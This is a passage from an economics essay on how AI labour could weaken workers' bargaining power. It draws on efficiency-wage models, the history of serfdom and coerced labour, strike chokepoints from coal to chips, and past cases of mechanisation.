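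Dube's *The Wage Compression that Persisted* finds that low-paid workers still had most of their wage gains in November 2025, although the 10th-percentile wage barely grew that year after inflation. Groundwork Collaborative's *Some Thoughts on the Labor Market* reports that wage compression ended in late 2023 and that low-wage workers have lost ground since, with quits and job openings back at pre-pandemic levels. Both accounts can be true if the recent losses are small compared with the earlier gains.

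### AI labour as a reserve army

Like Marx's reserve army, AI labour is ready whenever an employer wants it. It could also be harder to exhaust. A boom uses up the supply of unemployed workers, and new ones take 16 years or more to grow up, whereas employers could add AI labour as fast as they could get compute. Wages might then no longer rise at the peak of a boom.

In Shapiro and Stiglitz's model, however, an idle machine that is ready for use is not enough to discipline workers. It can lower the bargaining wage, but it doesn't lengthen a dismissed worker's search for another job, so the wage needed to prevent shirking at 5 percent unemployment is still 111.

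That changes once AI labour is cheap enough to use. Suppose it can do a person's work for 90 a year. Workers might offer to stay for 90, or even 40, but at 5 percent unemployment the employer couldn't count on them to work hard at that wage. Firms therefore replace some of them with AI, and unemployment rises. When it reaches 6.8 percent, the wage needed to keep people working hard has fallen to 90, the same as the price of AI. The same calculation gives the following results for other AI prices, assuming unlimited AI labour of equal quality.

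| Yearly cost of AI labour per job | Unemployment at which people cost no more |
|---|---|
| 111 | 5% |
| 90 | 6.8% |
| 71 | 10% |
| 50 | 21% |
| Below 35 | No level is high enough |

In *What is the Future of Work in the Generative AI Era?*, Liu relies on this kind of limit to automation. Following Marx, who also held that profit depends on wage labour, Liu expects displaced workers to become so cheap that owners lose interest in replacing more of them. That is plausible for the upper rows of the table. In the last row, however, falling wages would not stop the replacement. People would accept 30, but an employer would have to pay about 35 to be sure of their effort, even with nearly everyone out of work.

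As long as AI can do only some jobs, the people it displaces weaken the bargaining position of those still in work. Bookkeepers who lose their jobs to software apply for other office jobs, so anyone dismissed from one of those takes longer to find another. This is close to what Marx described, with AI in place of the Wiltshire farmers' machinery.

Replacing people with AI also removes the need to motivate them. An AI system may need checking, but its owner doesn't have to pay it a wage premium or threaten it with unemployment. If AI did all the work, the unemployed would no longer be a reserve of labour, because nobody would ever hire them, and owners would gain nothing from keeping them insecure. Kalecki's argument about discipline would no longer apply. In Shapiro and Stiglitz's model, employers have reason to dislike generous unemployment benefits because benefits raise the wage they have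 to pay, and that reason would disappear too. Owners might still oppose the taxes that fund the benefits.

### Closer monitoring

AI can also weaken workers without replacing them, by helping employers monitor them. Liu cites Amazon's use of algorithms to automatically fire delivery workers who miss standards such as delivery times. Aboobaker and Skott list the ability to monitor effort among the sources of employers' power, alongside weak unions.

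Better monitoring raises q in the no-shirking condition. If the firm catches shirkers twice as fast, so that q rises from 0.5 to 1, the required wage at 5 percent unemployment falls from 111 to 70.5. Doubling unemployment lowered the wage by almost the same amount, but Shapiro and Stiglitz predict that closer monitoring reduces unemployment, because firms hire more when labour is cheaper. With near-perfect monitoring, the wage would approach 30 even if very few people were out of work. Employers would then have both discipline and full employment, a combination Kalecki associated with fascism.

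Firms may also monitor more than is good for the economy as a whole. In a version of the model where each firm chooses how closely to watch its staff, Shapiro and Stiglitz find that taxing monitoring would raise total welfare. Slightly higher unemployment would motivate workers just as well, and the saving on supervision would outweigh the lost output.

Surveillance can also backfire. Aboobaker and Skott describe rival theories in which people work less hard when they feel unfairly treated, and being watched all day could make them feel that way. Wrongful dismissals also weaken discipline, because people who may lose their jobs whatever they do have less reason to work hard. If the software catches shirkers twice as fast but also wrongly dismisses a fifth of the hard workers each year, s doubles to 0.4 and the required wage at 5 percent unemployment is 110.5, almost exactly what it was before.

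## When scarce labour leads to coercion

An owner who needs workers can pay them enough to stay, but may also be able to force them to stay. In the wage models above, the worst an employer can do to a worker is dismiss them. But for much of history, employers could have workers flogged or jailed for leaving, and scarce labour gave them a reason to do so.

Domar (1970) argues in *The Causes of Slavery or Serfdom* that landowners have most to gain from unfree labour where land is plentiful and workers are scarce. If that is right, owners who need workers will not always make concessions to them.

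### Land without peasants

The economist Domar took the idea from Russian history. From the late 15th century Moscow fought long wars and could not support its soldiers from taxes, so it gave them estates. An estate earned nothing without peasants, and peasants were free to leave. The conquest of the Volga after 1552 opened up better soil, and so many people left central Russia that landowners competed fiercely for those who stayed. Over the next hundred years the government took away the peasants' right to leave.

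Suppose a peasant family can grow 100 bushels of grain a year on free land and needs 40 to live. A landowner who wants to hire the family has to offer 100, which is everything it would grow for him. If the law ties the family to his estate, he can take up to 60. Domar concludes that free land, free peasants and landowners who do not work cannot all exist together, although any two can.

If the population then grows until land is scarce, an extra family might add only 45 bushels. Hiring a family would then cost 45 bushels, and forcing one to work would save the landowner at most 5, which might not cover the cost of guards.

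Free land alone does not produce serfdom. In the American North it led to family farms. To impose serfdom, landowners also need a government that will act for them, and Domar could not explain when they would get one. He therefore expected a fall in population to have two conflicting effects, making peasants more valuable as workers and landowners more tempted to tie them to the land.

### After the Black Death

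The plague of 1346–53 made labour scarce across Europe. *In kind Wages and Labour Relations in the Middle Ages* (Claridge, Delabastita and Gibbs) estimates that it killed 45 to 65 percent of England's population.

England's rulers first tried force. An ordinance of 1349 required able-bodied people under 60 with no land or trade to accept work at the wages of a few years earlier, and made leaving before the end of their term punishable by prison. The Statute of Labourers of 1351 added detailed pay rates. These laws did not stop wages from rising. According to *Plagued by dear labour* (2014), which relies on the economic historian Gregory Clark's figures, real wages rose less than many people assume, but the gain lasted. Some lords abandoned their holdings, others accepted almost any terms their tenants offered, and money payments gradually replaced compulsory labour. Wage figures may not capture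 the whole change, because employers also paid partly in kind. Claridge and colleagues think historians have given too little attention to shifts in the mix of cash and payment in kind.

Further east, lords responded to the shortage by restricting peasants' movement, taking their land and demanding more labour, as Macmillan's *The Return of Serfdom in the East* describes. This took much longer than the changes in England. Bohemia passed its main laws between 1450 and 1500, and Russian peasants were still free in 1550, so the plague can be only part of the explanation.

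In *The Causes of Slavery*, an earlier version of his paper, Domar (1969) admits that his hypothesis does little to explain England after the plague. He suggests that English landowners were divided because the plague had hit some estates harder than others, and those who had lost most of their peasants wanted to attract peasants from other estates. Russia's magnates had also favoured free movement, because they could outbid smaller landowners, and serfdom advanced as the magnates lost power.

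The historian Robert Brenner argued in 1976 that labour scarcity could not explain the decline or the growth of serfdom, because both had followed the same shock. He thought the outcome depended on class struggle, meaning how well peasants and lords could organise against each other. The scholars he criticised included the historian Michael Postan and the economists Douglass North and Robert Thomas, who thought scarcity had freed western serfs by giving them vacant farms and town workshops to go to.

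Klein, Ogilvie and Edwards (2021) reply in *Was Domar Right?* that Brenner's comparison cannot rule out an effect of scarcity. Countries differed in their laws and politics, which could hide the effect of scarcity within each one. A fair test would compare places under the same laws.

### A model with wages and guns

Another reply is that scarcity has two opposite effects on coercion, and their relative size varies from place to place. *The Economics of Labor Coercion* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2011) sets this out in a model of one employer and one worker.

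1. The employer decides how much force to have ready, g, and offers a contract. Force includes guards, confiscated identity papers and friendly courts.
2. The worker accepts or runs away. Running away is worth ū − g, which is the worker's outside option minus the harm the employer can do them as they leave.
3. A worker who accepts chooses how hard to work. Effort, a, is the probability that the work succeeds, and success produces goods worth Px (the price times the quantity).
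4. The employer sees the result but not the effort, so the worker gets a wage for success and may get a punishment for failure.

The wage for success is

w = (1 − a)c′(a) + c(a) + ū − g

where c(a) is what the effort costs the worker and c′(a) is the cost of slightly more. Each extra dollar of force cuts this wage by a dollar. If the worker succeeds nine times in ten, that saves the employer 90 cents on average, but if the worker succeeds half the time it saves only 50. Employers who want more effort therefore use more force.

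A rise in Px makes effort more valuable and so increases coercion. A rise in ū, the worker's outside option, reduces coercion, even though it might seem that employers would use more force on people with somewhere better to go. A better outside option makes effort more expensive, so the employer settles for less of it, pays the success wage less often and gains less from force.

Workers who produced more earned more in the bargaining formula, but here the worker ends up with ū − g, and producing more makes them worse off by raising g. Domar's example is Eli Whitney's cotton gin, a machine for cleaning cotton that greatly increased the profits of American slavery. A better outside option helps a coerced worker by both raising ū and lowering g. Acemoglu and Wolitzky point out that such workers have a reason to learn skills they can use elsewhere and even to sabotage their employer's equipment.

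A labour shortage raises both the price of what workers produce and the pay they could get elsewhere. Coercion increases if the gap between Px and the outside option widens, as in these invented cases:

| Situation | Value of successful work | Outside option | Gap | Coercion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the plague | 100 | 40 | 60 | – |
| After it, with few towns and strong demand for grain | 130 | 50 | 80 | Rises |
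| After it, with many towns to run to | 130 | 90 | 40 | Falls |

The outside option also depends on where runaways end up. It drops by the average amount of force that employers use if half of runaways end up with another coercive employer, and by four times that amount if four in five do. Each employer's guards therefore make other employers' workers easier to hold.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky think the second row may describe eastern Europe, which had few, weak towns and sold grain to the west, and the third may describe the west. They consider this reading plausible but do not test it. It also does not fully answer Brenner, because the model takes the cost of using force as given, and that cost depends on who controls the law. Bohemia's laws against free movement followed the nobles' victory in the Hussite Wars in 1435, and Brenner thought such shifts in power were decisive.

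### Where scarcity tightened control

Klein and colleagues wanted a comparison under a single set of laws, which Bohemia offers. An earlier version of their study, Klein and Ogilvie (2017), uses a 1757 tax register covering 11,349 serf villages, 84 percent of which owed their landlord compulsory labour. Villages with more land per worker owed more labour. The effect was modest, but much larger when the count included the work of the draught animals that serfs had to bring.

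Serfs in Bohemia could not easily leave their landlords. They needed their landlord's permission even to move to another village on the same estate, other landlords had to send runaways back, and the crown forbade landlords to compete for serfs by demanding less labour. These rules also make the comparison more convincing, because if serfs had been able to move freely, harsh landlords might have driven them away and caused the shortages themselves.

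Estonia provides a sharper test, because plague made labour scarce on some manors but not on neighbouring ones. Raster (2023), in *Contagious coercion*, collected thousands of contracts that recorded how many days a week serfs had to work for their lord. The worst outbreak, in 1710–12, killed about 57 percent of the population. Losses on individual manors ranged from none to every serf, and Raster found no prior characteristics that predicted which manors within a county would suffer most.

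In 1732 serfs owed an average of 27.5 days a week for each haken of land, a local unit of about 6 hectares. A typical household held a quarter to half a haken, so its members together owed roughly 7 to 14 days a week. Where the fall in population was one standard deviation larger, serfs owed about 2.2 more days a week per haken. Using recorded plague deaths to isolate the effect of the disease, Raster estimates an increase of 5.3 days, though imprecisely. Two earlier plagues had much smaller effects. Scarcity increased coercion more where serfs had fewer outside options, as Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model predicts.

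Scarce labour doesn't always lead to coercion or concessions to workers. Owners can also invest in ways to produce with fewer workers. In *Labour Scarcity and Productivity*, Marczinek (2025) finds that northern European regions hit by plague in the 1710s shifted towards exports that needed more capital.

Coercion could increase with demand for labour in an industrial economy too. Under British Master and Servant law, it was a crime for workers to leave before their contract ended. Naidu and Yuchtman trace this law back to the Statute of Labourers in their *Web Appendix to "Coercive Contract Enforcement"*. In *Coercive contract enforcement* (2013), they use changes in the prices of textiles, iron and coal, which affected how valuable workers in those industries were for reasons outside any one employer's control. Prosecutions rose when an industry boomed. Workers under contract had the most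 to gain from leaving for a better offer during a boom, and the law let employers stop them.

Parliament abolished the criminal penalties in 1875, eight years after it had extended the vote to many working men in the towns. Wages then rose more in counties where prosecutions had been more common, which suggests that the threat of prison had been keeping wages down.

### Where workers could get away

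When Britain freed the slaves on its Caribbean islands in 1838, sugar planters still needed workers, but the workers could now try to live off small plots. Dippel, Greif and Trefler describe in *Outside Options, Coercion, and Wages* how planters lobbied governments to evict and jail people who farmed land without title. This made life outside the plantations worse, so plantation wages looked better by comparison.

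The published version (2020) follows 14 islands until 1913 and uses outside changes in how easily smallholders could avoid plantation work. Where avoiding it became easier, planters lost power, governments jailed fewer people and farm wages rose, even as fewer people worked in formal agriculture. Reduced coercion of smallholders statistically accounts for most of the rise in wages. Planters needed labour throughout, so their need for it alone does not explain why wages rose where they did.

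During the Mississippi flood of 1927, planters tried hard to keep their workers but failed. White planters in the Mississippi Delta depended on Black workers and sharecroppers, so some offered them protection from racist violence, and a few, such as LeRoy Percy, resisted the Ku Klux Klan to keep their workforce. But southern states also made it a crime to hire another planter's workers, or to be without a job and a home.

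*When the Levee Breaks* (Hornbeck and Naidu, 2014) describes a flood in which the Mississippi River broke through its levees in 145 places and covered 26,000 square miles. Red Cross camps held 45 percent of the Black population of the flooded areas in Mississippi, Louisiana and Arkansas. Local planters effectively controlled the camps. They could apply to have "their" workers returned, and guards beat people who tried to leave. Many left anyway, often for Chicago and other northern cities with jobs. An engineering journal reported that two-thirds to four-fifths of families had left some districts.

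Hornbeck and Naidu compare flooded counties with others in the same state that had followed similar paths before 1927, to separate the flood's effects from other changes. The Black population of the flooded counties fell immediately and did not recover. Landowners there then bought more machinery and ran larger farms. Counties near other big southern rivers, which had no such flood, showed little of this change. Land in the flooded counties did not become more valuable as farming modernised, which helps to explain why planters had fought to keep the old system.

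These cases show that owners' dependence on labour leads them to make concessions (step 3 of the argument) only where workers can leave and something limits the force owners can use to stop them. Coercion undermines workers' ability to withhold labour (step 2). A serf whose lord can have him brought back cannot credibly threaten to quit, however badly the lord needs him. Hyundai's employees met both conditions in 2026, since they could quit or legally strike. Many people still do not meet them. According to Raster, the International Labour Organization estimates that at least 27.6 million people were in forced labour in 2021, 2.7 million more than in 2016.

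### Workers nobody needs

Domar thought that workers whom nobody needs might at least escape coercion. Once a population has grown until an extra worker produces barely enough to live on, a free labourer costs little more than a slave and is less trouble, so there is no point in owning people. They become "free provided they stay poor". He saw this in western Europe around 1300, when serfdom was declining and many landless people were looking for work.

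The evidence for England is disputed. Postan argued that population growth in the 12th and 13th centuries made compulsory labour heavier, because serfs had nowhere better to go. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, a glut of workers can either increase or reduce coercion, because it both lowers the value of their work and worsens their alternatives. Coercion disappears in the model only when an employer no longer wants any effort from the worker.

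AI labour could bring that about for many jobs. Suppose it costs $5,000 a year to have AI do a job, and $8,000 a year to keep a person alive. An owner who forced someone to do the job unpaid would still have to keep them alive, which would cost more than using AI, so the owner would have no reason to use force. Nobody would offer a wage of $8,000 for the job either. People would be safe from forced labour in that job, but they could no longer live on its pay and would need land, savings or support from others. They might still face other kinds of force, such as from someone who wanted their land.

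The risk of coerced labour could also grow before it disappears, because people in jobs AI had not yet taken over would have fewer alternatives. In the table above, a fall in the outside option from 40 to 20 would widen the gap from 60 to 80 even without a plague, and employers who were free to use force would use more of it.

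## The power to stop production

A strike by easily replaced workers can cost an employer more than the loss of someone with a rare skill. Suppose 30 railway signallers walk out, the railway loses $2 million a day without them, and training new signallers takes three weeks. The strike costs the railway $42 million. Now suppose the only engineer who understands the timetable software quits, and the railway loses $5,000 a day for the year it takes to find another. That loss comes to about $1.8 million. The signallers have far more stoppage power, even though the engineer has the scarcer skill and probably the higher wage. Stoppage power depends on how much the employer loses each day and how many days pass before someone or something else can do the work.

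The sociologist Beverly Silver, in *Forces of Labor*, would say that the engineer has marketplace bargaining power, which comes from scarce skills or a tight labour market. The signallers have workplace bargaining power, which comes from their position in production. Wright (2000), in *Working-Class Power, Capitalist-Class Interests, and Class Compromise*, calls both of these structural power, because they come from workers' place in the economy. He contrasts them with associational power, which workers get by organising, for example in unions, parties or works councils.

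Workers in key positions have little power unless they act together, so organisers seek them out. *Carbon democracy* (Mitchell, 2009) recounts that in the 1940s the Communist Party of Iraq concentrated on organising workers in the railways, the port of Basra and the oilfields. In the oilfields it focused on K3, a pumping station that stood where the pipeline from Kirkuk forked and supplied other stations with fuel. Strikers shut K3 for two weeks in 1948, but their organisation and critical position did not protect them from force. The company then surrounded the station with machine guns and armoured cars and cut off the food supply. The strikers set out to march 250 kilometres to Baghdad, but the police trapped them on the way and their leaders went to prison.

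### Coal, oil and the chokepoint

Mitchell claims more broadly that coal gave workers unusual power to stop production and that oil took much of it away. By the end of the 19th century, industrial countries ran on coal that came from a few coalfields along a few railways and canals, so miners, railwaymen and dockers could cut off a whole country's energy. Miners also worked in pairs underground, with little supervision, and fought to keep that freedom. Between 1881 and 1905, American coal miners went on strike about three times as often as workers in major industries generally. In Germany, a wave of coal strikes in 1889 shocked the Kaiser into dropping Bismarck's hard-line social policy and backing labour reforms. Mitchell argues that such threats helped push owners and their political allies into accepting welfare programmes and universal suffrage.

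Oil takes fewer workers than coal to produce the same amount of energy. It rises under its own pressure, so workers stay above ground where managers can watch them, and pipelines and pumps do much of the work that railway crews and coal-heavers did. Oil is also easier to reroute, because a tanker can change its destination at sea if a strike closes a port. Coal typically moved through a single main channel with branches at each end, so a strike in the middle stopped the whole flow. According to Mitchell, American planners justified spending Marshall Plan money on Europe's switch to Middle Eastern oil partly as a way to weaken Europe's coal miners.

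However, historians have also found oil workers with considerable power to stop production and coal miners with very little. Mitchell himself lists major oil strikes in Baku, Venezuela, Mexico and Iran. The strongest counterexample to his argument came later, in the Iranian revolution. The Shah survived months of mass demonstrations in 1978, but Jafari (2018), in *Oil, labour and revolution in Iran*, finds that the oil strikes from September 1978 to February 1979 paralysed his state. *Linkages of oil and politics* (2019) argues that strikes on this scale cast doubt on the idea that oil's physical properties keep workers from mobilising. Mitchell's point about rerouting still partly holds, because buyers abroad could turn to other producers, though at much higher prices. The Shah, however, had no other oil to sell.

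The Iranian strikes also show that workers in a strong position to stop production are not always quick to strike. The few operators who kept the Abadan refinery's continuous process running were central to the plant, yet they were the last to join. Jafari attributes this partly to their small number and partly to their sense of responsibility for the whole refinery. He also finds that a shortage of skilled labour had made oil workers more confident about striking earlier in the 1970s, so scarcity mattered as well as position.

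Fushun in Manchuria, which became the largest coal-mining operation in East Asia, is the opposite case. In the Weatherhead East Asian Institute's *WEAI Author Q&A*, the historian Victor Seow describes how Japanese, Chinese Nationalist and Communist managers shared a faith in machines but still relied heavily on human labour. Miners there faced invasive controls and ever-rising output targets. Although mining coal put them in a critical position, they were not free to exploit it.

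The British miners' strikes show how much stocks and substitutes matter. The miners won large pay rises in 1972 and 1974, when oil was already widely used, because most of the country's electricity still came from coal. They lost in 1984–85, after the government had built up coal stocks and while power stations were burning far more oil than usual.

### When owners withhold investment

Owners can also stop production, by refusing to invest. The political scientist Charles Lindblom explained how in his essay *The Market as Prison* (1982). Suppose a government plans stricter pollution rules. Each firm considers its own expected profits, and some cancel new plants. Unemployment rises, voters blame the government, and it backs down. The firms don't have to coordinate, as workers do through a union, or intend to punish anyone. Politicians learn to avoid such policies in advance, which is why Lindblom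 calls the market a prison. He had already written in 1977 of the "privileged position of business". Blokland's *Politics is no Match for Business* illustrates this position with the dealings between Elon Musk and Brandenburg's social democratic government over Tesla's factory there.

Przeworski and Wallerstein (1988), in *Structural Dependence of the State on Capital*, tested this theory with a formal model and found it only partly correct. Once suitable taxes and transfers are in place, private investment can continue under "virtually any distribution of consumption" between wage earners and owners. The tax that makes this possible applies to profits that owners take out to spend, but not to profits they reinvest.

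For example, an owner with $100 of profit can spend it now, or invest it for a year at 10 percent and then spend $110.

| Tax | She can spend now | Or in a year, if she invests | Reward for investing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100 | $110 | 10% |
| 50% on all profits | $50 | $52.50 | 5% |
| 50% on profits taken out to spend | $50 | $55 | 10% |
| The same tax, starting next year | $100 | $55 | −45% |

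A tax on all profits makes investing less attractive. A tax on what she takes out halves her spending whether she waits or not, so she has as much reason to invest as she would with no tax. But in the last row, she would do better to spend everything before the tax takes effect. Przeworski and Wallerstein find the same problem in their model, where policies that don't reduce investment once in force do reduce it while owners expect them. A party that campaigns on such a tax could therefore cause a slump before collecting any money.

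Swank (1992), in *Politics and the Structural Dependence of the State in Democratic Capitalist Nations*, looked for this kind of pressure in 16 rich democracies between 1965 and 1984. Low business investment was associated with cuts in corporate taxes, particularly in economic crises, but the effect was small.

Lindblom's mechanism works largely through jobs. A firm that employs hardly anyone can still threaten to close or move, but if it did, the government would lose tax revenue and few voters would lose their jobs. AI labour could therefore reduce owners' power over governments as well as workers' power over owners. But if a government came to rely on a few AI firms for most of its revenue, those firms' threats would be more effective than before.

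### Disputes over replacement

On 3 August 1981 about 13,000 American air traffic controllers went on strike for higher pay and a shorter working week. Their skill was scarce, since a new controller took years to train, and the airlines depended on them, but the strike failed. Federal law forbade them to strike, and President Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 who ignored a 48-hour deadline to return. Supervisors, non-strikers and military controllers took over, and the government cut the number of flights to what they could handle. The union lost its legal recognition that October. The government could do without equally good replacements at short notice because it needed only enough cover to keep most planes flying and was willing to accept reduced capacity for years.

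Hollywood's writers struck for 148 days in 2023, and its actors for 118. They could stop most new production but not the sale of films and series the studios already owned, which is one reason the strikes lasted so long. AI could not yet write or perform a series well enough to replace them. The writers won a rule that AI output does not count as literary material, so a studio can't use it to reduce a writer's credit or pay. Studios also can't force writers to use AI, and they must disclose any AI-generated material they give them. The actors won a right to consent and payment when a studio makes a digital replica of them. For wholly synthetic performers, the studios promised only to notify the union and give it a chance to bargain.

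These contracts regulate AI without banning it, and they don't bind a company that makes films without union members. They protect writers and actors only as long as audiences want what unionized companies produce.

Dockworkers had a more immediate hold over their employers. In October 2024 about 45,000 of them closed ports from Maine to Texas for three days. Shippers could send some cargo to the west coast, but not nearly all of it, and an automated terminal takes years to build. President Biden could have sought a court order to suspend the strike for 80 days, but chose not to. The employers raised the pay increase they were offering from nearly 50 percent to 62 percent over six years, and the union went back to work while talks on automation continued. The contract that followed in early 2025 bans full automation and lets employers introduce some labour-saving equipment in return for job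 guarantees.

That exchange resembles a bargain Wright describes. He argues that owners lose as workers' organisations grow stronger, but that past a certain point owners can start to gain. One reason is that workers whose union has secured their jobs are more willing to accept new technology. The dockworkers' employers got some new equipment and six years of labour peace, though at a high price.

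A single contract covers dockworkers along the whole coast. Hyundai's Korean union, which won only talks about robots, has no members running the Georgia plant where the company plans to start using Atlas robots. Its members could halt Hyundai's current output but couldn't stop the company from using the robots in Georgia.

Office workers face a less visible threat. UNITE HERE Local 34 represents nearly 4,000 clerical and technical workers at Yale University. According to a union report described in *Yale clerical workers say automation is eroding their jobs* (Deminne, 2026), the university is shrinking this workforce through "passive automation" rather than mass layoffs. If the union's account is right, the process would be hard to strike against, because there are no dismissal notices to prompt a walkout and each unfilled post leaves one fewer person to join a strike.

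Some workers are trying to get terms agreed before that happens. Members of the New York Times Guild rallied in May 2026 for stronger AI protections, along with better pay, affordable health care and guaranteed hybrid work (photograph in Smith 2026, *As AI Threatens Tech Workers, Their Workplaces Become Sites of Class Struggle*). *Strike while AI is hot*, from the British think tank IPPR, proposes a legal requirement for employers to disclose their use of AI and to consult, or even negotiate with, their staff before introducing it. A right to negotiate would matter most where employers still need labour that workers can withhold.

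### How fast AI could fill the gap

AI labour changes a strike mainly by shortening the time it takes to replace the strikers. If software could take over the railway's signals within an hour, the signallers' walkout would cost about $83,000 instead of $42 million, and the signallers would be in much the same position as the potters whose employer had robots ready to replace them.

How quickly a firm could replace strikers with AI depends heavily on preparation. If an AI system already handles some of an insurer's claims, the firm could switch the rest to it within hours. It would mainly need more compute, because extra copies need no training. A firm that had never used AI would have to connect it to its records, write down what experienced staff know and check the results, which could take weeks or months. Physical work would take longer still to replace, because someone has to build and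 install the robots. Contract terms that restrict AI in ordinary times therefore also protect the ability to strike, by keeping the employer from having a tested substitute ready.

A substitute can help break a strike even if it does the work less well than the strikers. The controllers lost even though the system ran below capacity without them. If a strike would cost the insurer $1 million a day and AI can prevent 70 percent of that loss, the insurer can hold out more than three times as long for the same total loss. Unions have also traditionally persuaded or shamed people out of taking strikers' jobs, which they can't do with software.

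Workers who know this may do better to strike early, while the AI still performs poorly. But a long strike, even an early one, gives the employer a reason to invest in a replacement.

### Who could still stop the AI

AI labour also depends on people, at least for now, to build data centres, make chips and keep the electricity running. The effect of a strike would vary with which of these groups stopped work.

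| Workers | What a strike would stop | What would soften the blow |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre builders | New capacity | Existing data centres keep running |
| Chip-factory workers | New chips | Installed chips work for years |
| Power-station and grid workers | Electricity for data centres and everyone else | Backup generators and legal limits on strikes |
| Data-centre technicians | Repairs and upgrades | Spare machines and other sites |

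Only a strike by electricity workers could quickly shut down AI systems that are already running, but it would also cut off power to homes and hospitals, which would give a government strong grounds to intervene. Other strikes would slow AI's growth, which could be expensive for a company racing its competitors but wouldn't quickly restore a clerk's bargaining power.

A chip factory may keep producing for some time after its workers go on strike. When Samsung's largest union called its first strike in July 2024, the company reported no disruption to production at its highly automated plants, and the union's members returned to work within about a month without a deal.

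People in these positions may also have little reason to strike on behalf of workers whom AI displaces. An owner who depends on a few hundred technicians can afford to pay them very well. *Labor unions nationwide are navigating the explosive growth of AI* (Hsu and Martin, 2026) reports that American building unions are already benefiting from the data-centre boom, while other unions concentrate on protecting their members from AI. *The Labor Movement Is Divided Over How to Deal With AI* (Arria, 2026) describes a split within unions too, with ordinary members pushing back against some leaders who embrace the technology. The United States and Britain also restrict strikes in support of workers at other employers.

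AI may still create new chokepoints as it removes old ones. If thousands of offices rely on the same data centre, the people who maintain it could interrupt more work than the staff of any one office could. But operators can often move computing jobs to another site, much as oil companies redirected tankers, so a strike would have to cover many sites at once. Chip making looks more like coal, because the most advanced chips come from a small number of factories, mostly in Taiwan, and no other site could quickly replace their output. Even so, a strike there would take months to reduce the supply of AI labour, because the chips already in data centres would keep working.

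## What cheaper substitutes have done to workers so far

In step 4 of the argument, AI labour would replace the labour that workers withhold. Nobody has yet seen that happen to labour as a whole, but employers have often replaced particular groups of workers with machines, in many cases because those workers had become scarce or expensive.

### Scarce labour and the search for machines

The economic historian H. J. Habakkuk argued in *American and British Technology in the Nineteenth Century* (1962) that scarce labour made American manufacturers mechanise sooner than British ones. Americans could get farms cheaply, so factory owners had to pay workers well to keep them and had good reason to buy machines that did their jobs. Peter Temin objected in 1966 that capital was scarce in America too. Interest rates were higher than in Britain, which made machines expensive to finance.

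In *When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?* (2010), Daron Acemoglu worked out when Habakkuk's thesis should hold. Labour scarcity encourages technologies that lower labour's marginal product and discourages those that raise it.

A shortage of workers gives them an advantage, but it also encourages the use of machines that take that advantage away. Suppose an orchard has 1,000 crates of fruit to pick each day, and each picker can pick 100. A robot can pick up to 500 crates of whatever the pickers leave. With ten pickers the robot adds nothing, but with five it adds 500 crates. Better ladders would let each picker in a larger orchard pick 20 more crates, adding 200 crates with ten pickers but only 100 with five. A farmer who loses half the pickers therefore wants the robot more and the ladders less. With five pickers and the robot, hiring a sixth picker adds nothing to the harvest.

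### When the braceros left

From 1942 to 1964 the bracero programme let Mexican labourers work seasonally on American farms. According to NBER's *The Effects of Excluding Low-Skill Foreign Workers* (2017), nearly half a million came each year at the programme's peak, and they made up 40 percent of seasonal farm labour in many states. The US government ended the programme to raise wages and employment for domestic farm workers.

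Clemens, Lewis and Postel (2018), in *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy*, compared states that had relied on braceros with states that hadn't.

| States | Braceros' share of seasonal farm labour | Rise in farm wages, 1964–69 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | More than 20% | About 14% |
| 17 | 3–4% | About 14% |
| 23 | None | About 21% |

Wages didn't grow fastest in the top row, where they should have if the shortage had raised pay. Farmers there didn't hire many more domestic workers either. They mechanised tomatoes, sugar beets and cotton, and where no advanced machine existed, production tended to fall and stay down. San (2023), in *Labor Supply and Directed Technical Change*, found that patents rose sharply for the crops that had lost the most workers, especially patents for the most labour-intensive tasks, as Acemoglu's condition would predict.

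Other accounts of the same years describe large pay rises. The Center for Immigration Studies (2024), which favours less immigration, reports that the United Farm Workers union won a 40 percent raise for table-grape pickers in 1966, from $1.25 to $1.75 an hour. Working Immigrants' *Melons, pickles and post-Bracero employer response* (2017) cites an older estimate that, for winter melons, wages rose 67 percent and domestic employment grew about two and a half times, while total employment fell 22 percent.

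These figures are compatible with the state averages because farmers had no machine that could pick table grapes or melons. Pickers of those crops may have gained from the shortage while nobody could replace them. But wages were rising in every group of states, so a pay rise after 1964 doesn't prove that ending the programme raised pay.

Tomato pickers fared worse. Choices' *Innovations for a shrinking agricultural workforce* cites a 1970 estimate of around 1,000 percent for the gross social gains from the mechanical tomato harvester, far more than the possible losses to laid-off workers and small farms. Nobody compensated the losers or, in most cases, even identified them.

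### Threshing machines and robots

Threshing grain by hand was the main winter work for farm labourers in much of southern and eastern England. When farmers bought threshing machines, labourers lost their winter income. From 1830 they rioted, burning ricks and smashing machines, and sent farmers threatening letters signed "Captain Swing".

Bruno Caprettini and Hans-Joachim Voth used newspaper advertisements to find out where farmers had the machines. In *Rage Against the Machines* (2020), they report that parishes with a machine were about twice as likely to riot. They used differences in soil to check that machines had not simply spread to places that were already restless, since heavy soil suited wheat, the crop the early machines handled best. The link between machines and riots remained. Riots were less common where labourers could find other work nearby.

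The authorities hanged 19 people and transported nearly 500 to Australia. Even so, threshing machines did not return on the old scale for years, according to the historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé in *Captain Swing* (1969). The labourers could not have got this result by striking, since the farmers no longer wanted their work.

Industrial robots had a smaller effect. In *Robots and Jobs* (2020), Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo compared American local labour markets between 1990 and 2007. They predicted each area's exposure from how fast its industries adopted robots in Europe, to keep local economic troubles from distorting the result. One more robot per thousand workers reduced the share of people in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42 percent. The country added only about one robot per thousand workers over the period.

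German workers fared better, although Germany had far more robots per worker. Wolfgang Dauth, Sebastian Findeisen and colleagues found in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (2021) that new service jobs made up for the lost manufacturing jobs. Factories mostly kept their existing staff, often in new tasks, and hired fewer young people.

### Machines aimed at well-paid jobs

Employers have most to gain from automating jobs that pay worker rent, meaning wages above what equally skilled workers earn elsewhere. Suppose two equally skilled people work in a car plant for $40 an hour and a warehouse for $30, and a machine could do either job for $35. Only the car plant buys the machine. Its former worker takes a warehouse job and loses $10 an hour. The plant saves $5 an hour, but the economy spends $35 an hour on a machine to free up labour worth $30 elsewhere.

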